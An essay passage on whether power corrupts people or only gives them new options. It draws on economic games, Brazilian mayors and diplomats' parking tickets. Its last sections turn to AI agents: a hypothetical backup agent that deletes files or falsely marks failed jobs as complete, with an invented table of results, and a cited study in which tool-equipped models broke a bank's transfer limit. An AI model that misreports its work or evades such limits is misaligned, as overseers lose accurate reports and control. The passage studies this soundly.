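where *a* measures how much she cares about the follower and never changes. With three options, she compares the prosocial option with the antisocial one, which gives her 60 more points and the follower 80 fewer. She takes the antisocial option if 60 is more than 80*a*, so if *a* is below 0.75. The very antisocial option gives her 160 more points than the prosocial one and the follower 200 fewer, so she prefers it if *a* is below 0.80.

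A leader whose *a* is between 0.75 and 0.80 will therefore choose the prosocial option when she has three options and the very antisocial one when it is added as a fourth. If *a* is 0.78, the prosocial option is worth 373.8 to her, the antisocial one 371.4, the default 368.2 and the very antisocial one 377.8. She cares about the follower as much as before, but the new option takes slightly less from him for each point she gains. Compared with the prosocial option, he loses 1.25 points for every point she gains under the very antisocial option and 1.33 under the antisocial one.

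The same formula doesn't fit many of the actual leaders. A leader prefers the default to the prosocial option only if *a* is below 0.5, but she prefers the antisocial option to the default whenever *a* is below 0.83. The default can therefore never be her favorite, yet 16 of the 42 leaders in Giurge and colleagues' smallest version of the game chose it. The formula also implies that anyone willing to take the moderate antisocial option will take the very antisocial one when she can, but 14 of 43 leaders took the moderate one when both were available. Adding a dislike of inequality doesn't help if the leader loses a fixed amount for each point by which she is ahead of her follower, because that gives the same formula with different constants.

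Some leaders may have chosen the default because it meant changing nothing. Others may have felt guilty about harming anyone. Suppose a leader's *a* is 0.3 and she feels a fixed guilt worth 40 points whenever she lowers her follower's pay. The default is then worth 277 to her, the prosocial option 273 and the antisocial option 269, so she chooses the default. The very antisocial option is worth 333, so she chooses it once it is available. This could explain why the default lost more than half its share in the groups with one follower. It doesn't explain why some leaders stopped at the moderate option. They may have been particularly reluctant to leave someone with almost nothing.

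A theorist can explain any table of counts by adding a new kind of guilt for each type of leader. But the lump-sum version also predicts that this leader would stay with the default if the fourth option gave them only 60 extra points instead of 150.

In Bendahan and colleagues' model, guilt is proportional to how far the leader goes beyond the norm, so extra options can tempt a leader who used to keep to the norm only if power lowers guilt. If breaking the norm at all also brings a fixed amount of guilt, extra options can tempt that leader even if power leaves guilt unchanged. Neither experiment measured guilt, so we can't tell from the leaders' choices alone whether power reduced it.

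The effect of having more followers is harder to interpret, because adding followers also changed the old options. The antisocial option takes 60 points from a single follower, but 20 from each of three. Bendahan and colleagues deliberately kept the total loss the same, and they acknowledge that leaders may have felt they were doing less harm to each person.

The simple formula's prediction depends heavily on whether the leader cares about her followers' total or average pay. If she cares about the total, having three followers should make her kinder, because the prosocial option now helps three people, and she takes the antisocial option only if *a* is below 0.5. If she cares about the average, she takes it whenever *a* is below 1.5. Bendahan and colleagues found more antisocial choices with three followers, which fits a fixed concern for the average follower. Giurge and colleagues found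 almost no difference (10 of 42 versus 9 of 34), so the effect is in doubt.

### Raising power in stages

In their second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues increased some leaders' power over time. The 168 leaders each made 15 decisions in three stages of five. All began with one follower and three options, and 96 stayed in that position throughout. The other 72, chosen at random, received two more followers in the second stage and a very antisocial option in the third.

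Before assigning roles, the researchers asked all participants what a responsible leader should do. About 81 percent named the default, 16 percent the prosocial option and 3 percent the antisocial one. The researchers announced these results, so every leader knew what the group expected of her.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaders whose power grew** | | | |
| Antisocial in all five rounds | .20 | .25 | .39 |
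| Antisocial in no round | .40 | .34 | .22 |
| **Leaders whose power stayed the same** | | | |
| Antisocial in all five rounds | .14 | .13 | .15 |
| Antisocial in no round | .50 | .51 | .49 |

These are estimated probabilities, and "antisocial" again includes both antisocial options. The leaders who stayed in the same position hardly changed, so practice or boredom can't explain why the others did. The larger change came when leaders got the new option, while the change after they received more followers was small and just short of significance (p = .06).

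This timing fits an option effect, but it would also fit slow corruption. The extra followers always came before the new option, so if having more followers gradually corrupted leaders, they would also have behaved worst in the third stage. The experiment increased leaders' power but never reduced it. A fourth stage without the extra followers and the new option could have helped to separate the two explanations, by showing whether these leaders still took the old antisocial option more often than the comparison group.

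Bendahan and colleagues propose a different test. A leader would have the same options for treating one follower throughout, but would gain more followers and options outside that relationship. If she began to treat the original follower worse, the change could not be due to new ways of treating him. This test comes close to showing how she would act with her old options after gaining power, although the new relationships might still change how she sees the old one.

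Leaders who scored high on an honesty questionnaire made fewer antisocial choices in the first stage, and leaders who had behaved selfishly in an earlier game made more. But neither honesty nor selfishness predicted how much a leader's antisocial choices *increased*. Bendahan and colleagues conclude that honesty didn't protect leaders from the effects of power. A simpler interpretation is that traits that predict how someone handles her old options may not predict much about how she will respond to new ones. Leaders who took the most in the first stage still tended to take the most in the third (r = .79). High testosterone together with more power predicted a steeper increase in antisocial choices.

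Much of the gap between what leaders said about responsible leadership and what they did appeared even without extra power. Among leaders who had endorsed the default or the prosocial option, 53 percent of those who stayed in the same position chose an antisocial option at least once in the last two stages, compared with 81 percent of those whose power grew.

### Adding the chance to take

The dictator game usually allows only gifts. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, tested what happens when the dictator can also take money. Students at the University of Maryland played in pairs, and each received $5. The dictator received another $5 and could pass any part of it to the partner in steps of 50 cents. In a second version, she could also take $1 from the partner, and in a third, up to $5. Each dictator played only one version.

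Of the 24 dictators who could only give, 17 gave something (71 percent). Of the 46 who could also take $1, 16 gave something (35 percent), and of the 50 who could take up to $5, only 5 did (10 percent). Many dictators still did not make the most selfish choice available.

These results are hard to explain with the usual models of generosity. In those models, someone who chooses to give $2 likes other options less the further they are from $2, so she prefers giving nothing to taking $1. The option to take should therefore change the choices only of people who would otherwise have given nothing, and the share of givers should have stayed near 71 percent. Instead it fell to 35 percent, a drop that List found was statistically significant.

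Regularity allows more than this because it permits unusual rankings. A dictator might like taking $1 best, giving $2 next, and giving nothing least, perhaps because she wants either a profit or the satisfaction of being generous. Such people would move straight from giving to taking, but they can't account for the whole change. List's averages imply that about 10 of the 46 dictators took the dollar, which leaves about 20 who neither gave nor took. The share giving nothing would then have risen from 29 percent (7 of 24) to about 43 percent. A rise in the share choosing an old option violates regularity, but the standard error is about 12 points, so chance could explain it. List's experiment is strong evidence against the usual models of generosity but only weak evidence against fixed rankings in general.

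List speculates that people infer from the set of options which norm applies. When a dictator can only give, giving nothing is the meanest thing she can do. Once she can also take, giving nothing is a neutral choice in the middle, and she can show that she isn't entirely selfish just by leaving her partner's money alone. This is menu dependence, since she ranks giving $1 and giving nothing differently depending on what else she could have done. If List is right, the very antisocial option in the leader experiments could also have made the moderate one seem more respectable.

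List also considers a moral penalty for taking that is the same whatever the amount, much like the lump-sum guilt above. When dictators could take up to $5, nearly twice as many took the full amount as took $1 when that was the limit. We would expect this if many people refuse to do wrong for $1 but will for $5.

In a fourth version of the game, dictators could again take up to $5, but everyone had first earned the money by sorting mail for a charity for half an hour. Only 13 of 47 dictators took anything, and two-thirds neither gave nor took. The options were the same as before, so the change in behavior must have come from how the dictators saw the money. A researcher who compares people before and after a promotion therefore has to match such circumstances as well as the available options.

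People can still be very consistent about giving when the kind of choice stays the same. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked 176 students to divide tokens with a stranger under eight or eleven conditions. For example, a student might have 60 tokens, each worth one point if she kept it and two if she passed it on. In other conditions, each token was worth less if she passed it on. The researchers then picked one of the decisions at random and paid it out in real money.

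The experiment tested whether one stable preference could explain all of a student's choices, which requires that the choices not contradict each other. If she picks one division when another is affordable, she should not later pick the other when she could have the first with money to spare. This rule and its extension to longer chains of choices make up the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, the GARP in the paper's title.

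Only 18 of the 176 students broke this or a related axiom, and three of them broke one seriously. The test was reasonably demanding, since students choosing at random under eight conditions would have broken an axiom 78 percent of the time. About 23 percent of the students kept everything in every condition, 14 percent always gave both people the same amount, and 6 percent gave each token to whoever would get the most points from it. The rest fell between these types.

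In the leader game, none of the three exact types would switch from the prosocial option to the very antisocial one. A purely selfish leader takes the most she can in either version. A leader who wants equal pay or the highest total chooses the prosocial option in both versions. The leaders who switch would have to come from the majority who fall between these types, and how many switch depends on how much each cares about others.

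Andreoni and Miller varied how much there was to give and what giving cost, but they never let their students take from the stranger. They also left open whether preferences would shift with the rules of the game, the degree of anonymity or the wording. Their study and List's results together suggest that a person's past giving may predict her response to a lower price of giving far better than her response to a new option to take.

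### Power without new options

All of these experiments measured choices among options that differed between groups, so it is hard to tell whether the people themselves changed. A task on which powerful and powerless people have the same options is a better test, and Giurge and colleagues included one. After telling leaders about their followers and options, but before letting them divide the money, the researchers gave the leaders three moral dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give a patient in pain an overdose of painkillers. The leaders rated and ranked reasons for and against. Their scores measured how much weight they put on principles such as justice and the common good, as opposed to self-interest or convention.

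Leaders with three followers scored 6.6 points lower on moral reasoning than leaders with one, where the average score was 39. A difference in options can't explain this gap, because everyone had the same reasons to choose from. Leaders with four options scored 2.9 points lower than leaders with three, which was well within sampling error. The extra option raised self-interested choices without a detectable change in moral reasoning, as we would expect if it changed what leaders could do but not their values.

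This doesn't prove that their reasoning stayed the same. The estimate is imprecise and consistent with a fall of up to about 8 points, which would be larger than the effect of extra followers. The effect of followers also may not reflect a lasting change in values. Leaders with more followers tended to sit in larger sessions, and session size may have affected their answers. Giurge and colleagues also found no direct effect of followers on how leaders divided the money.

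David Kipnis's *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972) is the best-known early evidence that power changes people. Cislak, Cichocka and colleagues (2018) write in *Power Corrupts, but Control Does Not* that his experiments showed that powerful people keep their distance from others, treat them as objects and think less of their work. People can think poorly of a colleague's work without having power over him, so new options don't directly explain these attitudes.

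New options might still explain them indirectly. Kipnis thought power has bad effects because powerful people feel they control what happens. A manager who gives the orders may credit the results to her orders instead of the workers' effort, and she may be right. She would then have changed her mind about who deserves the credit without caring any less about the workers. If she still looked down on them after returning to their level, that would be stronger evidence of corruption.

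Mead, Baumeister and colleagues, in *Power Increases the Socially Toxic Component of Narcissism* (2018), tested whether power changes how people see themselves. They told some participants that they would be the "Boss" of a group task, with the right to instruct and evaluate the others and to divide the rewards. The rest expected to share control equally. While waiting for the task, which never took place, the participants filled in questionnaires about narcissism and about how willing they would be to misuse power.

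Among participants with high testosterone, future bosses felt more entitled to special treatment and were more willing to misuse power than other participants. Those with low testosterone showed no such difference. Because both groups answered the same questionnaires, their answers are evidence of a change in the person. But the test of whether testosterone mattered was significant only for misusing power (p = .039), not for entitlement (p = .091). The researchers asked how participants felt at that moment, while the bosses still expected to be in charge, so the change may have lasted no longer than the role.

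Many other studies, like the one with the annoying fan, only make people feel powerful, usually by having them recall a time when they had power. This method, called *power priming*, adds no options, so new options can't explain its results. If the results are sound, they show that feeling powerful can change a person's state of mind or make the downsides of bad behavior feel smaller.

These studies may not reveal much about real power. Participants may guess what the experimenter hopes to see, and Giurge and colleagues see the same risk in studies where people play a manager. Mead and colleagues also note that recalling power raised people's self-esteem in one study, but real control over a group task did not in two others, including Kipnis's. This counts against Kipnis's idea that power corrupts people by inflating their self-esteem, and against treating a memory of power as a substitute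 for having it.

Even if power doesn't change people's dispositions, it may not make those dispositions easier to see. The Association for Psychological Science's *Being in Power Does Not Always Magnify Personality* describes three experiments by Ana Guinote, Mario Weick and Alice Cai. In one, participants wrote down charities they liked and a week later chose which to support. When they had to name charities on a blank screen, people in powerful roles were more likely than others to name their favorites. When given a list of charities, powerful people tended to choose ones other than their favorites, while the list had little effect on people without power.

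In another experiment, participants with selfish or cooperative habits divided valuable tokens. When nothing in the situation suggested otherwise, powerful people followed their habits, and the selfish ones kept the tokens while the cooperative ones shared them. This pattern disappeared after cues that suggested the opposite behavior. Guinote explains that powerful people make quick decisions and rely more on automatic responses, which can come from their own habits or from the immediate situation.

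These findings are consistent with a fixed disposition, since a disposition includes how a person responds to a list or a cue. But they fit poorly with the saying that power reveals character, because an observer who watched a powerful person choose from the list would have learned more about the list than about her favorite charity. In the leader experiments, the fourth option was also a cue, because it drew attention to a large profit that leaders might otherwise not have thought about.

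Cislak and colleagues distinguished power over others from control over one's own life, both of which people gain with a high position. In a survey of 793 people in Poland, those who reported more power over others were more verbally aggressive, and those who reported more control over their own lives were less so, after adjusting for the overlap between the two. A survey of 445 American employees found a similar but weaker pattern for willingness to exploit others. In a third survey, of 557 Polish employees, top managers reported much more power and control than ordinary staff but were hardly more aggressive or exploitative, apparently because the two tendencies largely canceled out.

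These are correlations, so aggressive people may be better at getting power over others, or more likely to claim it. Still, they raise the question of whether leaders in the experiments took more because they had more options or because the added option always let them take more from someone else. More choice over one's own working hours, for example, adds options without adding a way to harm a subordinate. An experimenter could test the two explanations by adding a fourth option that is even kinder to the followers. If leaders rank the options in a fixed order, this should not make any of them take more. If having more choice is itself corrupting, leaders should make more antisocial choices even though the only new option is generous.

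## Field studies of officials whose resources or penalties changed

Unlike the leaders in the laboratory experiments, officials control real budgets for years. But comparing their behavior before and after they take office can't show why it changed. A promotion can give people new options, reduce the penalties they face and change their character at once, and those who get promoted may already have differed from those who don't.

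A *natural experiment* can separate some of these causes. A rule or an outside event changes the circumstances of some officials but not of similar ones, or changes them for everyone on a known date. Unlike a laboratory lottery, the event may change several things at once, so researchers have to work out which of them mattered.

### More money for Brazilian mayors

Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2013), in *The Political Resource Curse*, studied how extra federal money affects corruption in Brazilian towns and the quality of candidates for mayor. The towns' largest source of income is a federal transfer based on population, which provides about 40 percent of their revenue. The formula sorts towns into brackets, each with its own coefficient. A town of 10,188 people has a coefficient of 0.6 and a town of 10,189 has 0.8, so the second is entitled to a third more money if both are in the same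 state. The researchers studied this threshold and the next six, up to the one at 44,149 people. The mayor's government must spend 30 percent of the transfer on education and health but can use the rest as it likes.

One extra inhabitant shouldn't make a mayor less honest, so if corruption jumps at the population thresholds, the money is the likely cause. Brollo and colleagues measured corruption using audit reports on 1,202 town governments, from a federal program that has chosen towns by public lottery since 2003. Auditors found some irregularity in 79 percent of them, though this broad measure includes cases that may only be bad administration. In 46 percent they found something more serious, such as fraud, a rigged contract or inflated invoices.

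The researchers first calculated what each town should have received under the formula. Actual payments often differed, partly because amendments to the law had protected towns that lost inhabitants when they split in the 1990s. For each extra real (the Brazilian currency) that the formula assigned, a town received only about 0.63 reais more. They then compared corruption on either side of the thresholds, after allowing it to vary smoothly with population. For every extra 100,000 reais assigned by the formula, the chance of a serious irregularity was 1.4 percentage points higher. Dividing by 0.63 gives the effect of 100,000 reais received, which is about 2.2 points. The average town received 3.3 million reais, so 10 percent more money (330,000 reais) raises the chance by about 7.3 points.

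| Outcome | Average | Effect of 10 percent more money |
|---|---|---|
| Any irregularity | 79% | +4.7 points |
| Serious irregularity | 46% | +7.3 points |
| Share of audited money involved in serious irregularities | 2.1% | +0.9 points |
| Share of the mayor's opponents with a college degree | 44% | −2.7 points |
| Mayor wins reelection, if running | 59% | +4 points |

This method would fail if mayors could push their towns over a threshold, since those mayors might also be more corrupt. Brollo and colleagues found no unusual cluster of towns just above the thresholds in the population estimates they used, and towns on either side looked similar in the 1980 census. The standard error of the estimated increase in serious irregularities is about 2.7 points, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 12 points.

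The extra money could also have changed who wanted to be mayor. Brollo and colleagues argue that highly educated people have more to lose if they are caught stealing, because they have better jobs to go back to. A larger budget should therefore attract mainly less educated candidates. The fall in opponents' education fits this prediction, and it comes from a larger sample of 2,877 elections in which the mayor ran again.

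The opponents weren't in office, so they could have affected corruption only indirectly. A mayor who faces weak opponents can steal more and still win. To separate this from the direct effect of the money, Brollo and colleagues controlled for the opponents' education in their estimates of corruption. The estimates hardly changed, which suggests that incumbents' response to the money accounts for most or all of the effect. The researchers note that opponents' education differed too little across the thresholds in the audited towns to support a firm conclusion.

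Selection among the mayors is harder to rule out. Their education did not differ significantly with the size of the transfer, but education is a crude measure of honesty. The thresholds also date from 1981, so towns with larger transfers may have attracted a different kind of mayor long before the audits began.

A later reanalysis gives mixed support. Jiang (2024), in *The Political Resource Curse Redux*, applied the threshold method to a smaller sample and again found that extra money increased serious corruption, but found no reliable effect on opponents' education, possibly because of the sample size. Jiang also compared changes over time in towns that received more than the formula entitled them to, and found that extra money was associated with less corruption. This comparison is weaker evidence because the excess payments were not randomly assigned. As Jiang points out, higher levels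 of government may have favored towns they thought were honest.

### Did the mayors gain options or face lower costs?

A larger budget gives a mayor more to spend and more to steal. Brollo and colleagues' main explanation, however, is that it also makes stealing safer. In their model, a mayor with budget τ keeps an amount r for himself and spends the rest on public services, g:

g = θ(τ − r),

where θ is his competence. Voters can see the services but not the theft, and they judge the mayor's competence by the services. Suppose they expect him to spend everything on services. If he takes 10 from a budget of 100, services are 10 percent worse than expected. If he takes 10 from a budget of 200, they are only 5 percent worse, and he looks less incompetent. The same theft now costs him fewer votes, which is a cost change. The model also limits theft to a fixed share of the budget, so a larger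 budget raises the maximum he can take, which is a new option. His desire for money stays the same throughout.

The researchers could test the claim about votes because, by chance, some towns learned their audit results before an election and others only afterward. Mayors were less likely to win another term if auditors had exposed their corruption before the vote, often because they didn't run again. For serious corruption, this effect was weaker in towns with larger transfers, but the difference could easily be due to chance when corruption was measured broadly.

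Another detail also suggests that the larger transfers made stealing less risky for mayors. Other federal grants paid for most of the projects that the auditors examined, and a mayor could steal from those grants whatever the size of the general transfer. Abuse of those grants increased too, which should not have happened if the extra money had only given him more to steal. A weaker threat from voters could explain the increase, but so could a mayor who had become greedier. The evidence is imperfect because some of the audited projects also used unrestricted town money.

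Mayors also used larger transfers for good purposes. Brollo and colleagues cite research by Litschig, who found that extra money from the same program increased school spending and improved literacy.

### Parking tickets in New York

In New York, the penalties for diplomats' parking violations changed while their options stayed almost the same. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, examined violations by United Nations diplomats from 149 countries. Because of diplomatic immunity, police could ticket a diplomat's car but nobody could make the owner pay. From November 1997 to the end of 2002, diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, with fines totaling over $18 million.

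In October 2002, the State Department allowed New York City to remove the diplomatic license plates from any vehicle with three or more unpaid parking tickets. The city then removed plates from vehicles belonging to 30 countries. Unpaid violations immediately fell by about 98 percent, from 0.90 per diplomat per month before enforcement to 0.02 in the three years after it.

This change raised the penalty for something diplomats could already do. A diplomat could leave her car in a loading zone both before and after October 2002, but afterward she risked losing her plates. Most of the fall in unpaid tickets came from diplomats parking illegally less often, rather than from paying their tickets. When Fisman and Miguel counted paid tickets as well, violations still dropped by more than 90 percent.

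The speed of the change suggests that the diplomats' values stayed much the same. Officials from well over a hundred countries are unlikely to have all started caring about keeping fire hydrants clear within the same few weeks. More likely, they had always been willing to park illegally when they faced no penalty and to stop when they faced one. If so, the city could have had the same result in 1997 by threatening to take their plates then. Someone who saw only the later, nearly spotless record might have thought these diplomats were unusually law-abiding.

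The diplomats also differed greatly before enforcement, when none of them had to pay. Kuwait's diplomats left an average of 249 tickets unpaid per person each year and Nigeria's left 59, while Norway's and Sweden's left none. Across all the countries, more corruption at home predicted more violations in New York. Norway's score on a corruption index was associated with about 80 percent fewer violations than Nigeria's. These differences do not fit Glaucon's expectation in *The Republic* that a just and an unjust man would act alike once they had nothing to fear, which was roughly the diplomats' position on parking.

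Fear of punishment at home could explain some of the restraint. Fisman and Miguel searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories about diplomats' parking violations, most of them on the general problem or the crackdown. They also found no sign that diplomats who collected tickets early in their posting went home sooner. They treat neither finding as conclusive. If punishment at home was as rare as these findings suggest, the differences between countries came mainly from the norms diplomats brought with them. After the new penalties began in 2002, home-country corruption still predicted violations about as strongly as before, although violations were far less common.

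One finding suggests that the diplomats may have changed. The longer they stayed in New York, the more often they parked illegally, and the proportional increase was fastest among those from countries with little corruption. Fisman and Miguel consider two possible explanations. The diplomats may have learned that nothing would happen to them, which would be a change in their beliefs about penalties. Or years without penalties may have weakened their respect for the rules, which would be a change in their dispositions.

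The two explanations predict different behavior under enforcement. Diplomats who had only learned that tickets were harmless should have stopped once tickets became harmful, while those who had lost respect for the rules should have kept breaking them more often than new arrivals did. Among diplomats from less corrupt countries, almost all of the increase in violations with length of stay happened before enforcement, which fits the learning explanation better. But there were so few violations afterward that a lasting change in attitudes could have gone unnoticed.

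### Why power may look more corrupting than it is

Field studies like these bear on the political scientist Brian Klaas's argument in *Corruptible* that power corrupts, but less than we think. The book is based on more than 500 interviews with powerful people, including cult leaders and war criminals. Leading Blog's *Corruptible* (2022), a review of the book, lists his four reasons for thinking we exaggerate the effect. Leaders sometimes have only bad choices, so even the best one harms someone. Bad people get better at being bad with practice. Authority brings "more frequent—and more consequential—opportunities for wrongdoing". And powerful people are under more scrutiny, so others notice more of what they do wrong.

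The first three reasons fit the idea of an option effect. A minister may have to choose between two harmful policies, a choice she never faced as a clerk. Practice adds skills, which are part of an agent's option set, and opportunity is the clearest case of new options. Scrutiny does not fit, because it can make powerful people look worse even if their behavior has not changed.

Klaas argues that we count people's bad acts without asking how often they had an easy chance to commit one. The Brazilian results partly support him, since mayors with more money were more often corrupt. But if they had just had more chances and taken them at the same rate, the share of audited money involved in serious irregularities should have stayed the same. Instead it rose by 0.9 percentage points from an average of 2.1 percent. Something else must have made the mayors more willing to steal, and the best-supported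 explanation is that voters punished corruption less.

The New York study shows that opportunity alone is not enough to predict misconduct. Diplomats from Norway and Nigeria could all park by a hydrant without paying a fine, so predicting who would do it also required knowing something about their norms. The study can't show what new opportunities do, because the diplomats' opportunities hardly changed. A penalty caused the later dramatic change in their behavior.

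Klaas's other reasons explain less in these two settings. Officials don't need to rig contracts or block driveways to avoid a greater evil. Scrutiny is unlikely to explain the Brazilian results because a lottery chose which towns were audited, and the auditors did not work harder where budgets were larger. Learning may explain why diplomats broke more rules over time, but Klaas means learning by people who had bad intentions from the start, and violations rose most steeply among diplomats who began with few.

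In Carroll's interview *Brian Klaas on Power and the Temptation of Corruption*, Klaas says the evidence is very strong both that corruptible people seek power and that power changes those who get it. For the first claim, he cites studies in which students rolled a die 42 times and earned more for each six they reported. In India, where the civil service had a reputation for bribery, the students who cheated were especially likely to want to join it, while in Denmark, where the civil service is clean, the honest students wanted those jobs. The students had no public power yet, so the pattern is a selection effect.

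Klaas's evidence for the second claim is less convincing. He calls the psychology experiments "somewhat flimsy recreations of power", though he notes that nearly all of them point the same way. The game that Leading Blog cites as evidence appears to be the second leader experiment by Bendahan and colleagues. The more powerful leaders in that experiment also had an extra way to take money, so the result supports Klaas's point about opportunity at least as well as it supports the claim that power corrupts.

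Klaas also describes an experiment in which macaques could press one lever for banana pellets or another for cocaine. Dominant monkeys chose the pellets and subordinate ones chose the cocaine. When researchers regrouped the animals, their choices changed to match their new ranks. New options can't explain this, because every monkey had the same two levers. But the change reversed when the rank did, and a monkey's preference for cocaine is weak evidence of how a person would treat subordinates.

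### Old options after the change

Neither field study shows whether officials' rankings of their old options stayed the same. In Brazil, the researchers compared mayors of different towns and did not follow individual mayors as their budgets grew, so they couldn't see whether a mayor who stole more with a large budget would keep doing so after it shrank. The funding formula could provide such a test, because it cuts a town's grant when the population falls below a threshold. A mayor who was only responding to the extra money and weak control by voters should then return to her earlier level of theft from the other grants. If she keeps stealing more than similar mayors who never had the extra money, the larger budget probably changed her values. Researchers would have to account for any skill at stealing she gained while the budget was large, since she would keep it.

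Fisman and Miguel followed individual diplomats, but only as penalties became stricter. They write that their data can't show whether enforcement gave diplomats a lasting habit of obeying the rules. To find out, someone would have to remove the threat of losing their license plates and see whether they went back to parking in loading zones.

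## Tests of AI models with the same weights and different tools

Researchers can routinely restart a language model from the same point, which nobody could do with the mayors or the diplomats. They can save the weights, then run the model a thousand times with a tool and a thousand times without it. Both groups use the same model, so there is no selection effect. The runs don't change the weights, so the model can't get used to power from one run to the next. Researchers can also keep what the model reads about monitoring and penalties the same in every run.

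### Fixed weights and fixed values

If the administrator takes away the backup agent's command line and starts a new conversation with the old instructions, the agent will behave just as it did before it had the command line, because its weights and input are the same. Taking away a new option would reveal a lot about a mayor, but with a model whose weights are fixed, the test is only useful when something carries over, such as the agent's own notes or an unfinished conversation. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) sets out a design for testing the effect of an unfinished conversation. The model gets the same question without a tool, with a tool it doesn't need, and with that tool after an earlier exchange involving it.

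Fixed weights don't guarantee fixed values, however. A model learns about a tool by reading text that gives its name, its purpose and the inputs it accepts, and this text can change how the model ranks the options it already had. For example, once the backup agent reads about the command line, it might start noting failures in the log instead of reporting them.

The option-effect explanation requires that the model still make the same choices among its old options, which only a comparison of its behavior can establish. Having the same weights doesn't imply this, and neither does stating the same values. Anyone who has the file can check that the weights are the same. A tester can check the stated values by asking the model, for example, whether it is wrong to mark a failed backup as complete, but the answer is only more text.

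### Capability and propensity

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that the capabilities and propensities of AI systems are dispositions, like the fragility of a glass that nobody ever drops. For an AI system, the quantity to measure is

p(v | π, θ),

the probability of a behavior v, given the context π and the properties of the system, θ. The researcher holds the system fixed, varies the context and records how the probability changes.

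Some features of the context make a task harder, such as the number of digits in a sum. Voudouris and colleagues call these *demands*. A capability is how the probability of success changes with the demands. Other features are *incentives*, which affect what the system is inclined to attempt. They include how the user justifies a request, how urgent it seems and whether anyone appears to be watching. A propensity is how the probability of a behavior changes with the incentives. The backup agent's capability to free up space might depend on how many folders it has to search, and its propensity to delete files might depend on how badly the administrator seems to need the backup by morning.

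An average benchmark score depends partly on which problems the benchmark includes. Voudouris and colleagues compare a score of 62.5 percent on a set of math problems to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea by dipping in eight makeshift indicators, including a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. If five of the eight react, the tea has "a temperature of 62.5%". The number rises with hotter tea, but it also depends on which indicators were available.

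The same problem affects tests of harmful behavior. Suppose two agents each delete files in half of a benchmark's scenarios. The first deletes files half the time at any level of pressure, while the second always does so under high pressure and never under low pressure. They get the same score, but the second agent would be harmless in an office where pressure is low. An average can also hide whether an agent is unwilling or unable to delete files, since one that never deletes anything may be careful or may just get the command wrong.

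*PropensityBench* (2025) tries to separate what a model knows from what it would do. It gives models tools and strong incentives to take a harmful shortcut, because heavily safety-trained models rarely choose a harmful option in a neutral setting. This comes closer to measuring propensity than a quiz about dangerous knowledge does. But Voudouris and colleagues warn that tests meant to provoke bad behavior cover only a small part of the contexts a system might encounter. To measure a propensity, a tester would have to raise the pressure in steps and plot the response. *PropensityBench* is also designed to test the effect of pressure, whereas this section is about the effect of gaining a tool.

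Voudouris and colleagues list tool availability among the features of the context that might matter, but they also count a model with tools as a different system from the model alone, just as a glass in a protective box differs from the bare glass. Someone deciding whether to deploy the backup agent cares about the whole system. But if adding a tool creates a new system, no experiment could show that the old one stayed the same. To find out whether a change in behavior is an option effect, we have to treat the model as the subject and the tool as part of its context.

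### A test with three conditions

Suppose a researcher tests the backup agent on a full disk under three conditions. In the first, the agent has no command line and can report the failure, note it in the log or mark the job as complete. In the second, it has the same options, but its instructions also describe the command line in full and add that it is off tonight. In the third, the instructions change only "off" to "on", and the command line works, which gives the agent one new option.

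The table gives three possible results. All the numbers are invented, and each row stands for 1,000 runs.

| Possible result | Condition | Report | Note in log | Mark as complete | Delete and restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Option effect** | No tool | 70% | 20% | 10% | – |
| | Described, off | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| | Described, on | 42% | 12% | 6% | 40% |
| **Text changes the ranking** | No tool | 70% | 20% | 10% | – |
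| | Described, off | 50% | 15% | 35% | 0% |
| | Described, on | 30% | 9% | 21% | 40% |
| **Usable tool changes the ranking** | No tool | 70% | 20% | 10% | – |
| | Described, off | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| | Described, on | 30% | 9% | 21% | 40% |

Deletion reaches 40 percent in all three cases, so a researcher who counted only deletions couldn't tell them apart. In the first case, the description changes nothing, and the share of every old option falls once the tool works, which is the pattern expected from an option effect. In the second, the agent marks failed jobs as complete far more often as soon as it reads about the command line, although it can't do anything new. In the third, the description alone has no effect, but a working tool doubles the share of jobs that the agent falsely marks as complete. If the agent's ranking were fixed, an added option could not raise the share of an old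 one, so either its ranking depends on which options are available or it learned something from the word "on".

Without the middle condition, the second and third cases look identical. The rise from 10 to 21 percent has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But a thousand runs of one scenario show only how the model responds to that scenario. A general conclusion would require many scenarios and several wordings of each.

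The middle condition works only if the model treats the tool as off. If the tool's description is ordinary and a hidden filter blocks the calls, the model chooses as though the tool worked. The condition without a tool can also fail, because the model may try to call tools it hasn't been given. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss model, given 651 pieces of reasoning and no tool definitions, still tried to call tools that it apparently knew from training. It tried to call the most common of these in 4.8 percent of cases. A careful researcher would therefore count attempted calls in every condition.

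No published study appears to have run all three conditions. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) tests models with no tools and with "unavailable" tools, but the researchers make a tool unavailable by removing it from the list, so the model never reads its description. Other studies have run the first and third conditions, and a few come close to the second.

### Tools that make a harmful action possible

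In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B the job of transferring money at a simulated bank. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting a larger sum to get around the limit. Each model handled 50 requests of each of five types under three conditions: no tools, tools that carried out forbidden transfers, and tools that blocked them. There were 1,500 runs in total.

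With tools, Llama made or attempted a forbidden transfer in 63 percent of plain requests and in 85 percent of requests that presented the transfer as an internal adjustment. Mistral's rates were 0 and 76 percent. A model without tools can't transfer money, so we can't read these figures as increases from zero. In the runs without tools, Yu, Carroll and Bentley could only check whether the model's text recommended breaking the rules. Llama's text never did, but Mistral's did in up to 18 percent of cases, depending on the type of request. The paper's summary nevertheless reports perfect compliance for both models.

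Llama's results show that a model can behave very differently while its weights and stated rules stay the same. They leave open whether Llama changed how it ranked completing the task against respecting the limit. A model that always put the task first might still have explained the limit correctly when explaining was all it could do.

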